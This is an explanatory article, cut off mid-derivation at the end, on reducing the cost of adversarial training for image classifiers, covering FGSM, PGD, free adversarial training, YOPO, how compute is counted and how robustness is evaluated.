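# Cheap adversarial training: reusing gradients, the cost in epochs, and whether a single-step attack is enough

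## Why adversarial training is expensive and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network resistant to inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. At each training step, the developer alters a batch of pictures to raise the network's error, then adjusts the network to classify the altered pictures correctly. Finding the alterations usually takes several times as much computation as the adjustment, and since 2019 researchers have proposed many ways to reduce that computation.

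The alterations can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, by shifting pixel values by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the output by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives the attacker 3,072 inputs to move. Pictures from ImageNet,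 a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, have many more.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the network's output for picture x is from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this problem:

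$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixel values. The condition under the "max" limits each change to at most ε, the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, or 8 units on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a given picture that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no attack method can succeed within the radius.

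Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues searched the region around individual test images, using 100,000 random starting points for each image. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not find a much higher peak, which would make a good gradient attack an adequate substitute for the exact maximum.

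They used Danskin's theorem for the outer problem. Roughly stated, the theorem is that the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst perturbation. A developer can therefore find a perturbation, hold it fixed and make a normal weight update. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for real networks, but they found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

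### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves every pixel value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For example, three pixels might have values of 100, 150 and 200 and gradients of 0.3, −0.002 and 0.05. The gradients' signs are plus, minus and plus, so with a radius of 8 the altered values are 108, 142 and 208. The second pixel changes as much as the first, although its gradient is 150 times smaller in magnitude.

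For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the FGSM step gives the exact worst case. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, and the loss may behave differently eight units away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than the best possible perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one:

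$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for clipping, which moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, starting from a random point within the radius. With that radius, a pixel whose clean value is 100 can range from 92 to 108. Suppose it starts at 105 and the first two gradients are positive. The first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so clipping returns it to 108. If the third gradient is negative, the pixel moves back to 106, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

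### Why researchers gave up on single-step training

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to train on FGSM examples, and at first this seemed to work. Goodfellow and colleagues did so on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to ImageNet, using a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network rates least likely. At a radius of 8, the trained network classified 74.5% of the images correctly under this attack, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. It classified 77.6% of clean images correctly.

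The network lost almost all of this resistance when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attack step. Under this iterative attack, its accuracy at a radius of 8 was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. They also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and they saw no benefit.

Another result showed a flaw in FGSM as a test of robustness. A network trained on FGSM images scored 88.7% on FGSM images but only 76.6% on clean ones. This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the resulting change is so regular that a network can infer the label from it.

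Mądry and colleagues found the same failure on CIFAR-10, where it was even more pronounced. They trained a wide residual network in three ways and attacked each version at a radius of 8. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
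| PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Judged by FGSM alone, the second network is by far the best of the three. Against seven small steps it gets nothing right.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained how this can happen in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. When FGSM stands in for the inner maximum, a network can reach a low training loss in two ways. Either no harmful perturbation exists within the radius, or harmful perturbations exist but the loss surface curves so sharply near each picture that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. The training loss doesn't show which has happened, because the strength of the attack depends on the network's own weights.

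They then checked which kind Kurakin's ImageNet model was. They compared the directions of its one-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The trained model's gradients were also larger than the ordinary network's, so its loss surface had not simply become flat. An attacker did better without access to the model, since one-step perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused a 36.3% error rate on the trained model, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed from its own gradients.

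This evidence persuaded most researchers that robust training needs a multi-step attack, but it was too narrow to establish that conclusion. The FGSM training in the table began its step at the clean image, and Mądry and colleagues noted that at small radii FGSM finds perturbations close to those of PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on. Wong, Rice and Kolter reopened the question in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) by starting the step from a random point.

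### Counting full passes

Training proceeds in minibatches, small groups of pictures that the network processes together. One full pass consists of a forward computation through the network, which gives the loss, and a backward computation, which gives its gradient. Ordinary training needs one full pass per minibatch, to update the weights. FGSM training needs two, the first for the gradient with respect to the pictures and the second for the gradient with respect to the weights at the altered pictures. PGD-k training needs k + 1, or 8 for PGD-7, 11 for PGD-10 and 31 for PGD-30. Some papers leave out the final pass, which updates the weights. Wong and colleagues, for example, describe PGD training with N steps as N times slower than ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) includes it, counting K + 1 times the computation for K steps.

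An epoch is one run through the training set, and the total compute is the number of passes per epoch times the number of epochs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with minibatches of 128 an epoch has 391 minibatches. Ordinary training for 200 epochs takes 78,200 full passes. PGD-7 training takes 3,128 passes per epoch, so it reaches the same total in 25 epochs. A method that takes more passes per minibatch can therefore use less compute overall if it needs fewer epochs.

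Measured training times scale fairly well with the number of passes when the network and machine stay the same. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD-10 training took 5.3 times as long as a single-step method whose training time was within 2% of FGSM's. The ratio of passes is 11 to 2, or 5.5. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 for PGD-7, which is 6.9 times as long, while PGD-7 uses 8 times as many passes. One likely reason for the shortfall is that an attack step needs only the gradient with respect to the image, so the software can skip computing gradients for the weights.

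Hours are a much less reliable way to compare methods when the set-ups differ. A newer graphics processor (GPU) shortens every pass, as does arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The work in a convolutional network also grows roughly with the number of pixels, and a typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Wong and colleagues put the original PGD-7 training of Mądry and colleagues at 4,966 minutes. Their own PGD-7 run took 68.8 minutes, with a different network, a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer epochs, and mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Both runs made eight passes per minibatch, so none of the 72-fold difference came from an attack that needed fewer passes.

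In 2019, though, most laboratories still faced the slower training times. Shafahi and colleagues reported that standard PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one Titan X GPU. For ImageNet, the reference point was *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which used PGD-30 training for 110 epochs on 128 V100 GPUs. Training took 38 hours for a 101-layer network and 52 hours for a 152-layer one, so the smaller network used 4,864 GPU-hours, or about 200 days on a single GPU. Another group had used 53 P100 GPUs for ImageNet. Few university groups could repeat such an experiment even once, let alone tune it. Free training, which takes both gradients from one backward pass, was meant to solve this problem.

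### Measuring robustness

Training with fewer passes is useful only if the resulting network is as robust as one trained with more. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack. The PGD-trained network in the table above scores 56.1%, 50.0% or 45.8% depending on the attack. When an attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack sets that limit too high.

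An attacker can strengthen PGD by taking more steps, or by restarting it from several random points and counting an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Restarts can matter more. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack grew to 100 steps. When an outside tester also used 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

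More steps and restarts do not help an attack against gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead the attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks adapted to each of the seven broke six completely and one partly. PGD training was among the defences that withstood their attacks.

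They also listed warning signs: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with it, and random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The one-step ImageNet model that Tramèr and colleagues studied clearly shows the second sign. Such checklists help, but *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could overestimate robustness.

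Croce and Hein attributed the weaknesses of standard PGD to two features. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack with a mediocre perturbation. Its usual loss, the cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero when the network is very confident, and computer arithmetic can round that gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make the attack fail without changing any of the network's decisions.

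Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that a tester has nothing to tune:

- A version of PGD that begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far, using the cross-entropy loss.
- The same procedure with a loss that depends on ratios of differences between the output scores, which rescaling cannot affect. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
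- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the output scores and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran them on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00%, although the cross-entropy attack alone left it at 89.48%.

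Even the three-point correction is as large as many of the gaps between competing training methods, so we cannot rank the methods using scores from different attacks. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It was still in regular use in 2026, for instance in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

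## Free adversarial training: one backward pass for two updates

PGD-7 training makes eight full passes for each minibatch. The first seven only improve the perturbation, and only the last changes the weights. This is wasteful, because a backward pass runs from the loss through every layer to the image, so it can compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels together. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both gradients on every pass to update the weights and the perturbation. It makes about as many full passes as ordinary training.

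### The algorithm line by line

Before training, the developer chooses the perturbation radius ε, the learning rate τ and the number of replays m, which is how many times in a row the network trains on the same minibatch. The perturbation δ starts at zero. Training then goes as follows:

1. Divide the usual number of epochs by m.
2. Load a minibatch of pictures x with labels y.
3. Add δ to the pictures, compute the loss and run one backward pass, which gives a gradient for the weights and a gradient for the pixels.
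4. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
5. Move every value in δ by the full radius ε, up or down according to the sign of its pixel gradient, and clip the result to the range from −ε to ε.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the minibatch has had m replays.
7. Load the next minibatch, but keep δ as it is.

In symbols, each replay computes

$$g_\theta = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y), \qquad g_x = \nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

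and then makes two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\, g_\theta, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_x),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

Each replay takes one full pass, so dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, for example, 25 epochs with eight passes on each minibatch take 78,200 passes, as many as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

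Free training computes both gradients at the altered images x + δ, so it does not train on clean images except in the first replay of the run, when δ is still zero. The same reuse would not work in zero-start FGSM training, which computes its attack gradient at the clean image. Updating the weights from that pass would add a step of ordinary training.

The ImageNet code that Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) released stores the perturbation δ as an array with one slot for each position in a minibatch of 256 photographs. The code shuffles the training set, so each new photograph starts with a perturbation computed for an unrelated one.

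### One pixel through three replays

Suppose the radius is 8, a pixel's clean value is 100, and the previous picture in the same slot left a perturbation of +8 there. Suppose also that the pixel's gradient is negative in all three replays, so darkening the pixel would raise the loss.

| Replay | δ before | Value given to the network | δ after the step | δ after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | 108 | 0 | 0 |
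| 2 | 0 | 100 | −8 | −8 |
| 3 | −8 | 92 | −16 | −8 |

The weights change in every replay, first with the pixel at 108, then 100, then 92. In the second replay this pixel has its clean value, but the picture is still altered because many other pixels are shifted by +8 or −8. The final −8 carries over to the next picture in the slot. If that picture has a value of 180 at this position, training on it begins with the pixel at 172.

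With m replays, the network trains on a picture first with an inherited perturbation, then after each of m − 1 steps computed for that picture. With m = 2 there is only one such step, which makes the method similar to FGSM training. Each step equals the radius and δ starts at zero, so a pixel's perturbation can only be −8, 0 or +8, whereas PGD-7 with steps of 2 can also produce values in between.

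Free adversarial training also changes the weights during the attack, whereas PGD training keeps them fixed until the attack is finished. The perturbation used in the second replay comes from a gradient computed before the first weight update, so each perturbation is slightly out of date when it is used. This delay would do serious harm if one weight update reversed the signs of many pixel gradients. Shafahi and colleagues compared the signs of the gradient from the previous replay with those of a newly computed one and found that they were almost identical after three replays.

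### Why the perturbation carries over

That check was part of an exchange with reviewers. In the anonymous reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the paper neither justified carrying the perturbation over to the next minibatch nor tested what happened without it. The reviewer also wondered whether carrying it over pushed the attack towards a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network on many pictures.

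In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, Shafahi and colleagues reported that with m = 2, resetting δ to zero for each minibatch reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.72% under a PGD attack, compared with 33.92% under PGD-20 when the perturbation carried over. The reset turns the only step computed for each image into a zero-start FGSM step, and the network learned to mask its gradients, as earlier FGSM-trained networks had. An attacker could break it by adding random noise before an FGSM step.

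Giving each minibatch a new random perturbation worked about as well as carrying over the old one. So the inherited perturbation probably helps by moving the starting point away from the clean image, and there is little reason to think free training depends on a universal pattern.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The CIFAR experiments used a wide residual network, with the settings of Mądry and colleagues and a radius of 8. The table gives each network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images and its training time. The PGD-7 network is the one Mądry and colleagues released.

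| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 33.41 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 40.73 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 45.94 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training took five minutes longer than ordinary training and about a seventh of the time of PGD-7 training. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 was one point higher than that of the PGD-7 network, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. The robustness lead is too small to matter much. When Shafahi and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that compares the score of the correct class with that of the strongest wrong one, the two networks scored 46.60% and 46.52%. Free training gave similar results from run to run.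 Over five runs with m = 8, robust accuracy under PGD-20 with 20 restarts averaged 46.49%, with a spread of 0.19 points.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training pictures for each, free training did better than PGD-7 on both measures.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.84 | 0.00 | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 69.20 | 15.37 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 65.28 | 20.64 | 767 |
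| Free, m = 6 | 64.87 | 23.68 | 791 |
| Free, m = 8 | 62.13 | 25.88 | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 59.27 | 25.15 | 776 |
| PGD-2 | 67.94 | 17.08 | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 59.87 | 22.76 | 5,157 |

The lead over PGD-7 training is 3.1 points under PGD-20, but only 1.4 points (24.4% against 23.0%) under the attack with the other loss.

The reviewer who had asked about the carry-over also found the attacks too weak, since most of the tests used no restarts. Shafahi and colleagues responded by adding restarts and the second loss on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the scores held up. The reviewer raised the paper's rating from 5 to 7 but still wanted stronger attacks. As further evidence against gradient masking, Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test pictures for the m = 8 and PGD-7 networks. Both surfaces were smooth, and the loss changed most in the direction the gradient attack had found,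 which would be unlikely if the gradients were misleading. None of these 2019 scores comes from AutoAttack, which did not exist yet. The FastAT Benchmark of 2026 compares 21 methods, including free training, under one protocol.

### ImageNet on four GPUs

The practical gain was larger on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on one machine with four P100 GPUs. Each run took about 50 hours, or roughly 200 GPU-hours, compared with the 4,864 that Xie and colleagues had used on faster V100s. The figures are not directly comparable, because Xie and colleagues trained a network twice as deep against targeted attacks, which push a picture towards one particular wrong class. Free training defends against untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class. A reviewer asked for a comparison with the targeted results, but the reply did not include one.

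These are the results at a radius of 2:

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.04 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.21 | 37.01 | 36.25 |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.45 | 43.52 | 43.40 |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.64 | 42.00 | 41.89 |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.12 | 40.04 | 40.00 |

One reviewer thought a radius of 2 was too small to show much about robustness, and Shafahi and colleagues pointed to further runs with radii of up to 7, in which m = 4 again did best. They also compared free training with PGD training at a radius of 4, where PGD training gave better results. A ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2 correctly classified 64.1% of clean images and 36.3% of PGD-100 images, compared with 60.2% and 31.8% for the same network with free training at m = 4. However, PGD-2 training took 10,435 minutes, 3.46 times as long as the 3,016 minutes for free training.

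They called the PGD-2 results only slightly better and noted that a larger network almost closed the gap. ResNet-152 with free training reached 64.4% on clean images and 36.0% under PGD-100. But it took roughly 7,200 minutes to train, about 2.4 times as long as ResNet-50. At nearly equal accuracy, the time saving therefore shrinks from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.4. The larger network also needs more computation for every prediction.

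A longer attack can't explain PGD-2's lead, because PGD-2 takes only two attack steps for each image, while free training with m = 4 computes three. One possible explanation is that PGD-2 computes its whole perturbation for the current weights. Another is that it may have gone through the training set more often. PGD-2 makes three passes for each weight update, and its running time suggests that it made about as many updates as free training did, without repeating any minibatch. If so, it went through the training set about four times as often. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but PGD-2's lead of almost four points on clean images suggests that repeating minibatches lowered free training's accuracy.

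### The price of replay

With m = 4, the ImageNet code shortens an ordinary 90-epoch schedule to 23 epochs. It randomly crops and mirrors each photograph when loading it, and all four replays use that same version. The network therefore trains on 23 random versions of each photograph instead of 90.

Shafahi and colleagues worried that a network trained on the same few pictures several times in a row might fit them too closely and forget what it learned from earlier ones. To measure this effect on its own, they trained CIFAR networks on clean pictures with different numbers of replays, m. A few replays made little difference, but large values of m caused a steep drop in accuracy. At m = 16, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still above the PGD-7 network's 87.25%. Replay alone therefore lowered accuracy by less than 7.8 points even at m = 16, so it cannot explain all of the nine-point fall in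 clean accuracy that free training shows at m = 8, and the rest comes from training on altered pictures.

Clean accuracy falls steadily with m in all three tables above. Robust accuracy rises and then falls, peaking at m = 8 on the CIFAR sets and m = 4 on ImageNet. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy helps explain the peak. On ImageNet, the PGD-100 attack leaves about 51% of the m = 2 network's correct classifications unchanged. The share is 67% at m = 4 and 69% at both m = 6 and m = 8. Beyond four replays, a longer attack during training barely raises this share, while clean accuracy keeps falling.

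Shafahi and colleagues wrote that increasing m requires no extra computation, unlike adding steps to PGD. Another reviewer pointed out that this is true only while m is smaller than the number of epochs, and doubted that training would converge in a single epoch. This limit matters more as training schedules get shorter, as they did for every method from 2020 on.

The first reviewer asked how a developer could find the best value of m efficiently. Shafahi and colleagues suggested trying a few widely spaced values, each for a few epochs from a pretrained network. Full runs would be a poor substitute, because four complete ImageNet runs, one for each value in the table, take about 200 hours on their machine, longer than the 174 hours their single PGD-2 run took.

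### Does free training generalise better?

PGD-trained networks resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones, a problem called robust overfitting. The difference in accuracy is the generalisation gap. Free training beat PGD-7 on CIFAR-100 despite training with a weaker attack, and a smaller gap may be one reason. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) looked for a theoretical explanation in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*.

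Their analysis uses algorithmic stability. If a network is trained twice, on two sets of n pictures that differ in a single picture, and the final weights are nearly the same, then no single picture had much influence on them. The network should then do about as well on new pictures as on its training pictures. A limit on the distance between the two sets of weights therefore limits the generalisation gap.

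The proof needs several assumptions:

- The loss lies between 0 and 1. The loss and its gradient both change at a limited rate, with β as the limit for the gradient.
- The learning rate shrinks in proportion to c/t, where t counts the minibatches so far and c is a constant.
- The gradient with respect to the perturbation never falls below a fixed size.
- The attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, rather than to each pixel separately.
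- PGD training finds the exact worst perturbation every time.
- Free training starts each minibatch from a random perturbation instead of the previous one.

Let d be the expected distance between the two sets of weights. For PGD training, Cheng and colleagues derive

$$d_t \le \Big(1+\frac{\beta c}{t}\Big)\, d_{t-1} + \frac{2\varepsilon\beta c}{t} + \frac{2Lc}{nt}$$

where L limits how fast the loss can change. The middle term is the important one. A tiny difference in the weights can move the worst perturbation to the opposite side of the allowed region, a distance of up to 2ε. The two runs can therefore drift apart at every step, even when the minibatch does not contain the picture that differs, and a larger training set does not reduce this drift.

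In free training, both runs start from the same random perturbation and follow gradients that change gradually, so their perturbations stay close as long as their weights do. The middle term disappears:

$$d_t \le \Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{t}\Big)\, d_{t-1} + \frac{2L\lambda}{\beta n t}$$

The constant λ is at least βc and grows with the radius, the attack's step size and m. After T weight updates, the upper limit on the generalisation gap is of the order of

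$$\Big(\frac{T}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}} \;\text{for PGD training,} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\,T^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}} \;\text{for free training.}$$

If the training set doubles and T stays the same, the limit for free training halves. The limit for PGD training falls more slowly, by 29% if βc equals 1. Under the theory, free training should have a smaller gap than PGD training when the number of updates grows no faster than the training set, and its gap should shrink faster as the set grows.

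These are upper bounds, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. They attribute the advantage to updating the weights and the perturbation at the same time, but they derive a bound of the same order for random-start FGSM training, which updates them separately. In the proof, the advantage seems to come from replacing the exact worst perturbation with a few gradient steps, but PGD training in practice also uses gradient steps.

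Their experiments do show a much smaller gap. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 and the usual per-pixel limit. PGD-10 and random-start FGSM training ran for 200 epochs and free training ran for 200/m epochs, so all three made the same number of weight updates. The table lists robust accuracy under a PGD attack.

| Training | Training pictures | Test pictures | Gap |
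|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Random-start FGSM | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Free, m = 2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 |
| Free, m = 8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 |

The free network with m = 8 is 4.5 points more robust on test pictures than the PGD-10 network. Cheng and colleagues also attacked the m = 4 network without using its gradients, and it again did better than the PGD-10 network, so gradient masking is unlikely to be the cause. But a small gap between training and test robustness is not enough to make a network good. The m = 2 network has a gap of under ten points because it resists attacks poorly on both sets. The large difference between free training and random-start FGSM training is also hard to reconcile with their theoretical limits, which are of the same order.

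A simpler explanation is that free training goes through the data fewer times, so it has less opportunity to memorise it. With m = 8, it makes 25 passes instead of 200. Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, support this. With m = 4 (50 epochs), free training reached 99.8% accuracy on the training images and 14.5% on the test images, a gap as large as PGD-10's. The gap narrowed substantially only at m = 8 (25 epochs) and m = 10 (20 epochs). If updating the weights and the perturbation together were enough to prevent overfitting, it should have helped at m = 4 too.

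Cheng and colleagues also applied the idea to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and altered versions of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the free version had a gap of 11.4 points, compared with 35.3 for the ordinary version, but its test robustness was about the same, at 49.8% compared with 50.4%.

*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes robust overfitting in PGD training to the sign function in the attack. Gradients of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal, but their signs move a pixel in opposite directions. Free training uses the same function with a step as large as the radius, so the perturbations in two nearly identical runs can differ by 16 units at a pixel after a single step from zero. The proof of Cheng and colleagues avoids such jumps by using a Euclidean limit and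 a minimum gradient size, so it does not cover the per-pixel attack that most experiments use.

### Use as a research tool

Free training is still useful to researchers who need many robust networks and care less about the best score from each. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used it to train 36 ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with m = 4 and a radius of 2. They wanted to know whether adversarial examples made on a robust network also fool other networks.

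Awad and colleagues used four small networks to perturb 2,000 photographs, with a radius of 16, and tested larger networks on the results. Large networks that had been given free training classified 13.2% of the pictures correctly when the small networks had also been given free training, compared with 48.1% when the small networks had been trained ordinarily. Attacks made on the robust networks also worked better against ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on similar, more meaningful features, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, so a perturbation that disrupts those features in one network disrupts them in others.

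Their version of free training was weaker than the original. The attack moved each pixel by 0.6 per replay instead of the full radius of 2, so the three steps computed for a photograph could not move a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the allowed range. They also used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop training the convolutional networks. Their ResNet-50 classified 31.5% of images correctly under PGD-20 at a radius of 2. This was about 12 points below what Shafahi and colleagues had measured under PGD-10 and PGD-100 in 2019 with the same network, radius and number of replays.

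## Reusing first-layer gradients and old perturbations: YOPO and its relatives

Free training gets two gradients from each full pass but still needs a full pass for every perturbation step. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced YOPO, which needs much less computation for most of these steps because it computes them in the network's first layer alone. Other researchers reduced the number of attack steps by storing each image's perturbation and continuing from it when the image next came up.

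### Freezing the gradient behind the first layer

A perturbation δ affects the later layers only through its effect on the first one. If f₀ is the first layer and θ₀ its weights, the chain rule splits the pixel gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta,\, \theta_0), \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

The factor p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing it takes a forward and a backward computation through the rest of the network. The other factor involves only the first layer, so it costs very little in a network with dozens of layers. YOPO computes p once, holds it constant and takes n steps of size α:

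$$\delta^{s+1} = \delta^{s} + \alpha\, p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta^{s},\, \theta_0), \qquad s = 0, \dots, n-1$$

As in PGD, the perturbation must stay within the radius. After n steps, YOPO makes another full pass to compute a new p, and it does this m times for each minibatch. YOPO-m-n therefore takes m × n perturbation steps. It sums the weight gradients from the m rounds and updates the weights once.

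PGD-10 training takes ten perturbation steps per minibatch and makes 11 full passes. YOPO-5-3 takes 15 steps, and Zhang and colleagues count five full passes. Their weight update formula also uses the gradient at the final perturbation, which makes six passes if the formula is read literally. Either count is about half that of PGD-10.

Freezing p saves computation, but the true p changes whenever the perturbation changes, so the gradient becomes less accurate with each step that reuses the frozen value. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, its derivative is the same for every perturbation. With p frozen, all n steps then point in the same direction, and three steps of size 2 amount to one step of size 6.

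### The link to control theory

Zhang and colleagues derived YOPO from control theory, the study of how to steer a system that changes over time. They treated the layers as successive moments, the picture as the system's starting state and the weights as the controls. An adversary disturbs the starting state to make the final result as bad as possible. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that the best controls must meet at each moment. The conditions involve each layer's Hamiltonian, which here is essentially the layer's output multiplied by a vector called the costate. The costate is backpropagation's gradient with the sign reversed. Since the perturbation appears only in the first layer's Hamiltonian, Zhang and colleagues looked for the worst perturbation there. But the principle describes weights and perturbations that are already optimal, so it does not guarantee that training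 with a frozen p will reach them.

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, gave the first convergence proof. In simplified form, their limit on the error from an imperfect attack is

$$E(m,n) = A\, r^{\,mn+1} + B\,(n-1)^2$$

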